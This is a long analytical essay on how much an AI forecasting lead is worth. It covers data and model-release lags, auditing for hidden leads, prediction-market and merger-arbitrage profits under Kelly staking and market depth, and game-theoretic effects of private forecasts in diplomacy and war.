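Classified data can give a state a lead that no company can copy. If an intercepted message shows that a general has cancelled all leave, a forecaster with the message will do better than one without it, however good the other's model is. The lead lasts until the event happens or the rival finds out by other means. A state without its own frontier laboratory can still use such data by running an open-weight model on its own computers, so the secrets never reach a foreign company.

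An AI laboratory can see what its users ask, which gives it information that rivals cannot buy. If employees of a dozen banks asked the same chatbot about one competitor's solvency one afternoon, the laboratory would have a warning before any newspaper had the story. Only another service with many users could collect similar information. Privacy law and customer contracts may forbid this use, and there is no public evidence that any laboratory does it, but an auditor should check it as a possible source of a lead.

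The cost of computing power is a weak barrier to a rival with only a few important questions, since each forecast costs a dollar or two. It matters more to a rival that wants to forecast everything. At $1.50 each, 10,000 forecasts a day cost about $5.5 million a year, which a large hedge fund could afford but a hobbyist could not. The cost may also fall quickly. Lightning Rod, a company that trains forecasting models, says its cheapest setting costs $3.30 per 1,000 forecasts and was more accurate than every frontier model in the company's own tests.

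### Unreleased models

Hobbyists can't build a frontier base model, but they soon get a free one that is nearly as good. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher estimated score. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for 2023 to October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

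These figures come from an index of general capability. The lag can be longer in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. None of these figures measures the lag in forecasting.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. Second, the index leaves out models without enough public results, and laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to match it, the laboratory has a three-month lead over its own paying customers and a seven-month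 lead over users of open-weight models.

In 2026 laboratories held back some of their strongest models, or gave them only to selected customers, because of cyber risk or alignment (getting a model to do reliably what its developers intend). Such restrictions can also affect forecasting. A laboratory that keeps a whole model in-house gives its own staff a forecasting tool that nobody else has, though blocking only requests for help with hacking doesn't affect forecasters.

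We mostly don't know how much better such a tool would be, but there is at least one public measurement. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that xAI entered an early version of its Grok 4.20 model in ForecastBench in October 2025, about five months before developers could rent a beta version. xAI used a simple method in which the model could search the web and posts on X and run short programs, and xAI averaged eight of its forecasts. Its difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.102. The startup Cassi got the same score with an elaborate scaffold around o3 and GPT-5, two models that anyone could rent. The superforecasters still scored 0.017 better than both.

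In this case, an unreleased model gave its owner no lead over a well-built scaffold. However, Cassi's system also reconsidered its forecasts when they differed sharply from market prices, and without that step its score was nearly 0.01 worse. Since prices are public, the step can't give anyone a lead over the market. Grok may have forecast better on questions with no market price, although it too could have found prices by searching the web.

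A laboratory also doesn't need the best general model to lead in forecasting. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, the beta version of Grok 4.20 scored 48 on an index of general ability, while the two leading models scored 57. An analyst who looks only at general rankings could miss the best forecaster.

Google DeepMind has a ForecastBench entry code-named green-tree. Until shortly before July 2026, it was the only entry ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published green-tree's rank but not its method, so outsiders can't tell whether it is an unreleased model or a scaffold around a public one.

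The claim that laboratories act on such forecasts rests on rumour. In a footnote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander passes on a reviewer's suggestion that AI companies already base strategic decisions on advice from unreleased internal models, but he says the reviewer has "minimal inside information". Schwarz imagines a laboratory in a dispute with a government asking its model how likely an official is to relent if the company proposes a particular export control. He has signed confidentiality agreements with several laboratories and says there is no evidence that this happens. The public precedents are of laboratories hiring human superforecasters, as OpenAI did to help evaluate the release of GPT-4 and DeepMind later did for Gemini.

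### Turning months into accuracy

A lag in months shows how much worse a rival's forecasts are only when combined with the rate at which models improve. In the autumn 2025 round, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than plain bots, and Metaculus estimated that base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Astral Codex Ten cites Metaculus's finding that a good scaffold is worth nine months of improvement in base models, or about 8 points at that rate. The four-month lag of open-weight models amounts to about 3.6 points.

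ForecastBench provides a separate estimate, since its best AI score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, or by 0.00125 a month. The last column below is the square root of the Brier gain. As before, this assumes the leader is calibrated and already uses everything in the rival's forecasts.

| Lag | Metaculus points | Leader's probability for the correct answer if the rival gives 60% | Brier gain at ForecastBench's rate | Typical disagreement |
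|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.6 | 62% | 0.005 | 7 points |
| 6 months | 5.4 | 63% | 0.008 | 9 points |
| 9 months | 8.1 | 65% | 0.011 | 11 points |

The nine-month row is close to the lead of slightly more than 0.01 that Alexander's scores implied for the best AI forecaster over an ordinary model. The agreement is reassuring, but all these numbers are rough:

- The advantage of 5 to 11 points corresponds to anything from six to twelve months. It is also probably too high, because Metaculus measured the five bots that had done best, and some of them will have been lucky.
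- Progress isn't steady. The team of top bots gained almost 19 points on the Pros in the nine months or so before spring 2026, about two points a month. At that rate, a four-month lag would cost 8 points.
- ForecastBench's rate compares a model from 2024 with a later one that could search the web, so some of the improvement may come from the search.
- The four-month lag is for general capability, and Grok 4.20 shows that a model's rank in forecasting can be quite different.

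The nine months also measure the size of the scaffold's advantage, not how long it lasts. In nine months, a rival that only waits will have a base model as good as today's best AI forecaster, but by then the leader will have put its scaffold around the new base model and be ahead again. A rival that builds its own scaffold may need only Liang's 150 hours.

The lag of open-weight models is different because their users can't end it by working harder. They reach each level of accuracy four months after the frontier does, and by then the frontier has advanced. If a question will be settled in ten weeks, an open-weight model that matches today's frontier will come out too late to help forecast it.

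### Leads that nobody announces

Schwarz argues that a profitable forecasting lead could stay hidden indefinitely. Hedge funds have hired superforecasters and know the research on forecasting, but they are extremely secretive, and a fund that found a way to profit from better forecasts would have good reason to hide it. Makers of coding tools, by contrast, earn money by selling them to as many people as possible, so there is plenty of evidence of what those tools can do.

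Trading records might not reveal the lead either. Schwarz describes a fund that tried to trade on Bitcoin's volatility, the size of its price swings, in the first five minutes after news such as a drone strike. A fund that judged faster than others whether the news mattered could bet on larger or smaller swings and close the bet within those five minutes. He doubts that anyone watching Bitcoin's volatility would notice.

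A calculation supports him. Suppose the market price implies a 50% chance of an event, and a trader correctly believes the chance is 60%. If the event happens, the trader's Brier score on that question is 0.09 better than the market's, and if it doesn't, it is 0.11 worse. The average gain is 0.01, which is small compared with the effect of luck on any one question. An observer who knew every one of the trader's forecasts would need about 750 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead, and one who saw only anonymous trades would have far less evidence.

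The absence of visible winners is therefore only weak evidence against such a lead. This argument is much stronger for a fund that trades in secret than for a company that sells its forecasts, because any customer can test the company's forecasts. None of this is evidence that such a lead exists, and Schwarz says he has no idea whether the funds' forecasting makes money.

Measuring a system's lead is fairly easy for anyone with access to it. FutureSearch uses pastcasting, which tests a model on past events while letting it search only a stored copy of the internet from before those events. The company evaluated Claude Fable this way within 24 hours of its release. An auditor inside a laboratory could do the same before release. Running 750 questions through two systems would cost at most about $3,000 at Schwarz's prices.

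xAI has entered an unreleased model in ForecastBench, and a laboratory that won't admit an auditor could do the same. A preliminary ranking usually appears about ten days after an entry, once at least 225 dataset questions have answers, and the main ranking appears after 50 days. But ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so the public may learn that a strong system exists without learning who owns it.

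An outside auditor could check for several signs of a hidden lead:

| Sign | What to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts than any public system | Both systems' answers to the same several hundred questions | Answers leaked into a test on past events |
| Long internal use of a model before release | When staff first used it, and when customers could | Safety testing |
| Forecasts in decision papers | Whether board papers quote a model's probabilities, and which model gave them | Staff used a model that anyone can rent |
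| Exclusive data | Licences that stop a publisher from selling to others | The data are for another product |
| Staff reading users' queries | Access logs and the reasons recorded in them | Fixing faults or investigating abuse |
| Forecasting on a very large scale | How many questions the system answers each day, and for whom | Paying clients asked them |

Only the first of these measures accuracy. The others show where a lead might come from or whether anyone is using it, and a firm could have all five without forecasting better than its rivals. An auditor who finds several of them has good reason to ask for the test.

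## Estimating what a lead earns in markets

A trader profits only from what the price doesn't yet reflect, so a bank could forecast better than all its competitors and still earn nothing from it. To estimate what a lead earns, an analyst works out the edge on each bet, how much the trader should stake, how many independent bets the trader can find, what trading costs, how much money the market can absorb, and how rivals respond. The calculation is easiest to follow in prediction markets, where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and its price is also an estimate of the event's probability.

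### The edge and the stake

A trader's edge is the difference between its better-founded probability and the market price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 50 cents, and a calibrated trader gives the event a 64% chance. That 14-point gap is the typical disagreement at the lowest of Alexander's three ceilings. The contract pays 64 cents on average, so the trader expects to make 14 cents on every 50 cents spent, a return of 28%.

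Staking everything would still be foolish, because a single loss would leave the trader with nothing. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money gamblers should stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. For a contract with price *c* and an event with a higher true probability *q*:

Kelly stake = (*q* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In the example, this is 0.14 / 0.50, or 28%. A trader with $100 spends $28 on 56 contracts. If the event happens, the contracts pay $56 and the trader has $128. If it doesn't, the trader has $72. Since each bet multiplies the money left by the previous one, the right quantity to average is the logarithm of wealth:

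Expected growth = 0.64 × ln(1.28) + 0.36 × ln(0.72) ≈ 0.04

Over a long series of such bets, the trader's money grows by about 4% per bet. The table gives the same calculation for other edges. Its last column assumes the trader pays 52 cents instead of 50 and adjusts the stake to match.

| Trader's probability | Kelly stake at 50 cents | Growth per bet at 50 cents | Growth per bet at 52 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
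| 55% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 64% | 28% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 74% | 48% | 12.0% | 10.2% |

Halving the edge from 10 points to 5 cuts growth to a quarter, because growth depends on the square of the edge. Growth is roughly twice the trader's lead over the market in Brier score when prices are near 50%.

A trader needs good calibration as well as an edge, because the Kelly formula leads an overconfident trader to stake too much. Someone who believes the chance is 64% will stake 28% of their money, but if the true chance is 57%, the money won't grow, even though each bet has a positive expected return. Staking half the Kelly amount is safer. It keeps about three-quarters of the growth if the chance really is 64%, and the money still grows by 1% per bet if it is 57%.

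### How many bets, and how much luck

According to Hindustan Times, one of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Growing money about 55,000-fold at 4% per bet takes about 275 bets, or nine a week over seven months, if the bets are independent and free of fees and the trader can always buy the number of contracts the formula gives.

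Luck makes a huge difference over 275 bets, even for traders with an edge. About one in six traders who bet this way would finish with less than $20,000, and another one in six with more than $190 million.

Someone without any edge could also multiply their money 55,000 times by luck. In a fair market without fees, the chance of ever doing so is at most one in 55,000, whatever they bet on. If a million people tried, we would expect at most 18 to succeed, and newspapers would write only about them. But few people gamble that aggressively, and there is other evidence that Preseen is skilled. Its bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup and, according to Astral Codex Ten, beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. Skill is therefore the more likely explanation, although both articles report only the total, not the individual trades.

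Bets are often less independent than they look. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. One of them, a version of Grok 4.20, was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and finance. Five days later it lost 9% within a few hours, when several related positions lost money together. The rules limited each model to 15% of its account in any one market, but such a limit doesn't help much when one weather system decides several markets. Kelly's formula is for one bet at a time, so a trader who holds ten related contracts has to stake far less on each.

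### Costs and capacity

A market usually has two prices, one for buying and a lower one for selling. Zhang and colleagues report that the spread between them is often 2 to 5 cents. If the prices are 52 and 48 cents, a buyer pays 2 cents more than the midpoint. This reduces growth by about a quarter for a trader with a 14-point edge, but by almost two-thirds for one with a 5-point edge. A trader who sells before the event is decided loses money to the spread again.

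An order also needs somebody to take the other side. The models in *Prediction Arena* often tried to buy or sell when no contracts were available at their price.

This limit on bet size soon matters more than compounding. By the last of the 275 bets, Preseen's developer would have had to stake more than $500,000 on a single contract, but Scott Alexander writes that traders can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

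To see why, suppose every 1,000 contracts bought raise the price by one cent. The trader starts at 50 cents and keeps buying until the price reaches 64 cents, since any further contract would cost more than it is worth. It ends up with 14,000 contracts at an average of 57 cents. They cost $7,980 and pay $8,960 on average, so the expected profit is $980. A trader with $10 million would make exactly the same amount. In general, if *D* is the number of contracts that would move the price by a full dollar (here 100,000):

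Expected profit per market = *D* × edge² / 2

Averaged over many markets, the squared edge equals the trader's lead over the market in Brier score. Doubling that lead therefore doubles the profit, as does doubling the market's depth. At $980 per market, making $1.94 million takes about 2,000 markets, or 65 a week for seven months. The trader can make the first few tens of thousands of dollars by compounding, but after that, profit depends on how many mispriced markets there are.

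Alexander asked Preseen's founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, which would make him about $200 billion. The founder said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

### What traders have actually earned

FutureSearch's record on Kalshi is more modest. Its portfolio began at $100,000 and grew by 6% between June and early September 2026. In The Transcript Desk's transcript of a video interview, Schwarz says the company trades once a week, mostly in high-volume markets about geopolitics. FutureSearch publishes its trades, which makes this record easier to check, but Schwarz says the profits fluctuate wildly and the sample is small.

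The company also claims success with stocks. In August 2025 it published a stock ranking based on forecasts of each company's fundamentals, and Schwarz says that ten months later the portfolio looked extremely good. Alexander heard that it was beating the market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which combines bets on some stocks with bets against others so that general market moves cancel out. He adds that this could be luck. If the value of such a portfolio typically swings by 15% a year, luck alone would produce a gain of at least 25% over ten months about once in 30 tries. Startups whose portfolios did badly also have no reason to tell a journalist about them.

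Even a genuine trading profit may have little to do with forecasting. Schwarz says that the AIs making money on Polymarket, another large prediction market, mostly use other methods:

- **Market-making.** The trader offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52, and earns the difference from people who want to trade at once.
- **Arbitrage.** If "yes" costs 45 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 50 cents on another, buying both costs 95 cents and always pays a dollar.
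- **Trading on news.** A program reads an announcement and buys before slower traders have reacted.

He thinks the same is true of finance in general, where most investors exploit market patterns rather than try to predict the future better than others. A very profitable AI therefore isn't necessarily a very good forecaster.

Alexander gives another reason bots can make large profits without being more accurate than the best people. A human may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right probability, for a bet of a few thousand dollars. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. Its profit comes from the number of bets, which a rival with equally accurate human forecasters can't match.

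Ordinary models have done badly when trading on their own. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, all six models in *Prediction Arena* lost money on Kalshi, with losses from 16.0% to 30.8%. Grok 4.20 lost 20%, although an early version had one of the best AI scores on ForecastBench. Doing more research didn't help, and the models usually lost money when they sold early.

We can learn little from these results about the best AI forecasters. The models had a search tool and a notebook but no forecasting scaffold, and between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were about the weather, where specialised forecasts are hard to beat. On Polymarket, where the models could choose among all markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over a month, though one of them never traded. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 6.02% there, but it traded for only three days, used pretend money, and didn't need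 anyone to take the other side of its trades.

### Is there an edge in deeper markets?

Larger profits require markets that can absorb more money, but more traders watch these markets, so an edge should be harder to find. Some evidence comes from Alur and colleagues, who tested Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster on 322 actively traded prediction markets about politics, economics and technology, at five dates each. The AI was less accurate than the market price, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). A combination that gave the price two-thirds of the weight and the AI one-third did better than either, with 0.106.

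A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the market and still give its owner an edge. If the price is 50% and the AI forecasts 70%, the combined forecast is about 57%, and the trader should buy. The gain over the price, about 0.005, corresponds to a typical edge of 7 points and growth of about 1% per bet. Paying 52 cents instead of 50 would roughly halve that growth. Alur and colleagues ignored trading costs but point out that a real trader couldn't.

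Merger arbitrage involves much larger sums. Suppose a company's shares cost $40 and a buyer offers $50 each. The shares rise to $48, not all the way, because the deal may fail. If they would fall back to $40 after a failure, the price implies that the chance of success is

(48 − 40) / (50 − 40) = 80%

An investor who correctly thinks the chance is 90% expects the shares to be worth $49 and gains $1 on each, or about 2%. That return is low for a 10-point edge because the investor keeps most of the money even if the deal fails. But a fund can buy far more shares than Kalshi contracts. If it could invest $100 million at that price, it would expect to make $2.1 million on one deal, more than Preseen's developer made in seven months.

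*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for forecasting such deals. Twelve research agents read filings, shareholder registers and records of earlier mergers, and a language model turns their findings into a forecast. For training, another model wrote a report on each past deal as if the outcome were unknown, but used hindsight to choose which evidence to emphasise. On 404 large deals in 42 countries, announced between February and December 2025, the system scored 0.151 (lower is better), compared with 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices. General models with the same information scored between 0.201 and 0.259, so the specialised training produced most of the improvement.

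However, Jajal and colleagues used a modified Brier score that gave successful and failed deals equal total weight, even though about 84% of the deals went through. This favours forecasts that are too pessimistic. Someone who always answers 84% gets an ordinary Brier score of 0.134, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With equal weights, the score for always answering 84% worsens to 0.366, while the score for always answering 50% stays at 0.25. The training data also included extra copies of failed deals, which may have suited the system to this measure. The system also did well on a version weighted by the available profit, but that version still gave successes and failures equal weight.

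The test used past deals, and the paper reports no trading profits. The system's forecasts correlated at only 0.36 with the market's, so they may contain information that investors lack. Jajal and colleagues use the system to advise analysts and portfolio managers, not to trade by itself.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models about 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search. On the later questions, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), while always answering with the overall share of events that happened would have scored about 0.216. That shows some skill, but the study didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so nobody can calculate a market edge from it. The more useful finding for an investor is that Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, so renting the newest model doesn't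 guarantee a lead.

Private investments often have no public price. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a working draft, compared predictions by models and people for 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Both read the same anonymous summaries and predicted which projects would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the project pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the best of three investors with MBA training. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the investor's. With so few projects, that difference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

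If a venture fund could pick companies that much better, it might earn a great deal, because a few investments usually produce most of the returns. The Kickstarter projects raised anything from $10 to $481,926, but a project can raise a lot from backers without becoming a valuable company. The fund would also have to persuade founders to accept its money, because the founders of a promising company can choose their investors.

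### How rivals respond

Once the trader in the earlier example has finished buying, the price is 64 cents, and anyone can read the trader's forecast from it for free. If trading always revealed forecasts this completely and immediately, traders would have little reason to pay to make them.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, a 1980 paper by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that prices cannot reveal all information if gathering it costs money. If they did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to do it. Prices would then contain no information, and a single person who gathered some could make large profits. The market can only settle in between, where prices are wrong often enough that the profits from correcting them cover the cost of the research.

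In their model, some traders pay a cost *k* for information about an asset's return, and the others try to infer it from the price. They can't do so perfectly because the supply of the asset also varies at random. A high price may mean good news, or just that few people are selling. Traders keep buying the information until it no longer makes them better off, which happens when

Variance for uninformed traders / variance for informed traders = *e*^(2*ak*)

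The variance measures how uncertain each group still is about the return, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If information is expensive, the uninformed remain much more uncertain than the informed. As the cost falls towards zero, the ratio falls to one and uninformed traders can infer from the price almost everything the informed traders know.

AI has greatly reduced this cost. In the market where 1,000 contracts move the price by a cent, a forecast pays for itself only if $50,000 times the squared edge exceeds what the forecast costs. The price has to be wrong by 45 points to justify paying $10,000 for a team of human superforecasters, but only by half a point to justify a $1.50 AI forecast. The spread raises the minimum for AI to a few points, and a trader also has to pay for all the forecasts that match the price. Even so, thousands of small markets that weren't worth a professional's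 time are now worth forecasting with AI.

Cheap forecasts also attract competitors, as Preseen's founder has begun to find on Kalshi. Competition is worse when traders use similar models. Li and colleagues found that their models tended to make large errors on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.62 on events after the models' training. Traders who rent such models will often see the same opportunity, and the first to buy takes the profit. Csaszar and colleagues expect that once everyone has good AI forecasts, advantage will depend on who has exclusive data, asks better questions and acts faster on the answers.

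Competition of this kind can be wasteful. In Hirshleifer's example of the two factories, knowing next year's weather was worth $50 to the trader. Suppose five funds each spend $9 trying to learn the weather first. Each has a one-in-five chance of gaining $50, an expected gain of $10, so entering the race is worthwhile. Together they spend $45, and the economy produces what it would have produced anyway.

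The same applies to speed. If one fund corrects a price a minute before another would have, it may earn $980, but hardly anyone else benefits from having the right price a minute sooner. But if a shipping company learns from the price months in advance that a canal will probably close, it may save millions by changing its routes, and the trader receives none of that. Trading profits are therefore a poor measure of what a forecast is worth to society.

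### Analysis and inside information

Some very good trading records come from information that the trader had no right to use. In the United States, insider trading generally means trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to a company's shareholders or to whoever entrusted the trader with the information. A similar rule in derivatives law covers event contracts on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi.

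Drawing better conclusions from public facts is lawful, even if nobody else has reached them. An investor who uses an AI to find a clause in a public hundred-page merger agreement that lets the buyer easily withdraw can legally bet against the deal. If a lawyer working on the merger gives the same AI a confidential letter from the regulator, trading on the resulting forecast would normally be illegal, even though the calculation is the same.

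The preamble to the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 follows the same principle. Research and estimates based on public data aren't inside information in themselves, but they may become so if the market routinely expects their publication and they help to set prices. If investors came to wait for a famous AI forecaster's monthly inflation forecast, its owner could break the regulation by trading just before publishing it.

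An AI laboratory that reads its customers' questions is a harder case. If it traded on what a dozen bankers had asked about a competitor, it could be misusing information given in confidence. Whether it was would depend on the contracts and on what the laboratory's staff knew. Misuse would be even harder to judge if the system had been trained on millions of private conversations, because nobody may be able to tell which conversation influenced a forecast.

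An analyst estimating what a forecasting lead earns should leave out profits from inside information. They don't show that the trader forecasts well, and a court can take them away.

### When market gains could be decisive

The gains reported to date are far from decisive. Preseen's $1.94 million would make a person rich but is trivial compared with what the large AI companies invest. Prediction markets are too small for decisive gains, and a forecaster good enough to win there quickly uses up its best opportunities.

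Markets for shares, bonds and currencies are deep enough for much larger gains, but even there a lead would take a long time to produce them. If FutureSearch's 25% was entirely due to skill, and a fund with $1 billion could earn that much every year, it would need 31 years to reach $1 trillion. If rivals caught up after nine months, the fund would have gained only 18%. The return would also fall as the fund grew, because its trades would move prices further, and investors who kept losing to it would trade less or buy better forecasts themselves.

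A fund's rivals can also stop it by means other than forecasting. Exchanges can limit the size of positions, and governments can tax profits, freeze accounts or break up companies. To gain a decisive advantage, a private fund would have to turn its money into something these institutions couldn't easily take away.

A forecasting lead is most worrying when the profits it earns can be used to extend it. A laboratory with an unreleased model could trade secretly in several deep markets and spend the profits on exclusive data and computing power, which would make its next model even better. To get far ahead this way, it would need a large edge over prices that professionals already watch, bets independent enough of one another that bad luck would not ruin it, and several years without a competent rival. No public trading record comes close to showing all three, though the best records may be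 secret.

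## Estimating what a lead is worth in diplomacy and war

The value of a forecasting lead in diplomacy and war depends on how rivals respond to it. A trader can buy from strangers who never learn what the trader knows, but a government's rivals watch it closely and may change their plans because of its lead. Sometimes their response leaves the government worse off than if it had known less.

### Forecasts that nobody reacts to

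Some decisions involve no opponent. Suppose a government thinks this year's harvest has a 30% chance of failing. A failure would cost the country $100 million, but buying foreign grain now for $40 million would prevent the loss. Waiting costs $30 million on average, so the government waits.

Now an AI forecaster gives it a better forecast. In one year out of three the system puts the chance of failure at 70%, and in the other years at 10%. The government buys grain when the forecast is 70%, for $40 million, and otherwise waits, at an average cost of $10 million. Its average cost over all years falls from $30 million to $20 million, so the forecast is worth $10 million a year. In general:

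Value of a forecast = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it

If the system had only ever forecast 25% or 35%, the government would have waited every year, and the forecasts would have been worth nothing but done no harm. As Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) explain, information can't have a negative value for a lone decision-maker who maximises expected results, because they can ignore whatever doesn't help.

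*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) shows that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision only if adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second.

Blackwell's condition is stricter than a comparison of Brier scores, because a forecaster with a better Brier score can still be less useful for a particular decision. Suppose half of all border crises turn violent. Forecaster X gives half of the crises an 80% chance of violence and the rest 20%. Forecaster Y gives one in ten a 100% chance, another one in ten 0%, and the rest 50%. If both are calibrated, X has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20. But a government that evacuates its citizens only when violence is at least 90% likely would never act on X's forecasts, while Y's would help it in one crisis out of ten.

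### When a rival knows about the forecast

Unlike harvests, other governments respond to forecasts. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses an example by the economist Martin Osborne in which learning more makes a player worse off. The same payoffs can describe trade between a small country, which can open its market or keep it closed, and a large country, which can trade fairly or impose one of two tariffs. Only one of the tariffs would be profitable, and neither country knows which.

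If the small country opens its market and the large country trades fairly, both gain 2. The profitable tariff would give the large country 3 and the small one nothing, while the other tariff would give both nothing. If the large country doesn't know which tariff is profitable, choosing one gains it 1.5 on average. This is less than the 2 from fair trade, so it prefers to trade fairly, and the small country can safely open its market.

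Suppose the large country buys an AI forecaster that can tell which tariff will be profitable, and the small country finds out. The small country now expects the large country to impose that tariff, so it keeps its market closed and gets 1. The large country also gets 1, instead of 2. Promising to ignore the forecast doesn't help, because the small country knows the large country would gain by using it. Game Theory 101, a teaching site, describes more generally how ignorance can make a promise to cooperate credible.

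If the large country had bought the system secretly, it would have gained 3. It may therefore want to hide its lead as well as its forecasts.

This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. An informed player can still use its old strategy, which guarantees at least its old result whatever the opponent does. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, note that no such ranking of information is possible for games in general, because extra information can shift the outcome for or against a player. Bassan, Gossner and Scarsini (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a class of games in which everybody benefits from extra information.

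A battle is close to zero-sum, so better forecasts are unlikely to hurt a commander. Diplomacy usually mixes common and opposing interests, so a forecasting lead may be valuable, useless or harmful there.

### War as failed bargaining

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war harms both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Each could instead pay $20 to fight a war with a 50% chance of winning the full $100. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

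More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> the two sides' costs of war, and 1 the value of the whole prize. If neither side minds or enjoys risk, both prefer peace whenever

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < A's share < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Because war destroys lives and resources, there is always a settlement that both states prefer to fighting, as long as they can divide what they are disputing. Fearon looks for reasons why they might fail to reach it. One is that states have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and an incentive to lie about it. Another is that they can't trust each other to keep the agreement.

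If each state in the $100 example were sure it would win, each would demand at least $80 and no split would satisfy both. Fearon argues that fully rational states should disagree about their chances only if one knows something the other doesn't. But he finds it entirely plausible that real analysts with the same facts disagree because some handle complexity better. A better AI forecaster could create such a disagreement between two governments with the same information.

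### Two private forecasts

To see when a private forecast helps its holder, suppose A offers B a share of a prize worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. A thinks B has a 50% chance of winning. B has a better forecast of that chance, which is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Each side would lose 0.15 by fighting, whoever wins.

If B's chance is 40%, war is worth 0.25 to B. If it is 60%, war is worth 0.45. Suppose A knows that B has such a forecast but doesn't know the result. If A offered 0.25, half the time B would accept and A would keep 0.75. Otherwise B would fight, and A would expect 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. Offering 0.25 is therefore worth 0.50 to A on average. A instead offers 0.45, which B always accepts, and keeps 0.55.

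B then receives 0.45 whatever its forecast is. If B had shared the forecast, A would have offered 0.25 or 0.45 depending on the forecast, and B would have averaged 0.35. B therefore gains 0.10 on average from secrecy, all of it taken from A, much like the trader's gain in Hirshleifer's example of the two factories.

Now suppose B's forecast is equally likely to be a 30% or 70% chance of winning, and each side loses only 0.10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.20 or 0.60 to B. Offering B 0.60 would guarantee peace but leave A with 0.40. Offering 0.20 gives A an average of (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50, because B accepts if its forecast is 30% and fights if it is 70%. A therefore offers 0.20, and war breaks out half the time. B averages 0.40, the same as if it had shared its forecast, while A averages 0.10 less than it would have if B had shared.

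The outcome changes again if A doesn't suspect that B has a better forecast. A then believes B's chance is 50% and offers the least that B would accept at those odds.

| B's forecast | What A knows | A's offer | How often war follows | B's average | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% | The forecast | 0.25 or 0.45 | Never | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 40% or 60% | That B has one | 0.45 | Never | 0.45 | 0.55 |
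| 40% or 60% | Nothing | 0.35 | Half the time | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 30% or 70% | The forecast | 0.20 or 0.60 | Never | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 30% or 70% | That B has one | 0.20 | Half the time | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30% or 70% | Nothing | 0.40 | Half the time | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If nobody suspects the lead, war breaks out half the time in both cases. With the 40/60 forecast, even B would do better if A knew about the lead, because A would then be more careful.

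Let *d* be the distance between B's forecast and A's 50%, which is 0.10 for the 40/60 forecast and 0.20 for the 30/70 one. If A knows that B has a private forecast, A makes the safe offer as long as *d* is smaller than the cost of war to each side, and B's gain from secrecy equals *d*. When *d* exceeds the cost of war, A gambles and B's gain disappears. B can therefore gain at most the cost of war, and making its secret forecast more accurate beyond that point only causes wars.

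Because *d* is the typical disagreement between the two sides, its square is B's lead in Brier score, which is 0.01 for the 40/60 forecast and 0.04 for the 30/70 one. Alexander's scores implied that the best AI forecaster had a lead of slightly more than 0.01 over an ordinary model. If that lead carried over to forecasts of war, which nobody has shown, a state could use it to gain about a tenth of what was in dispute, provided that the damage each side would suffer in a war exceeded that amount.

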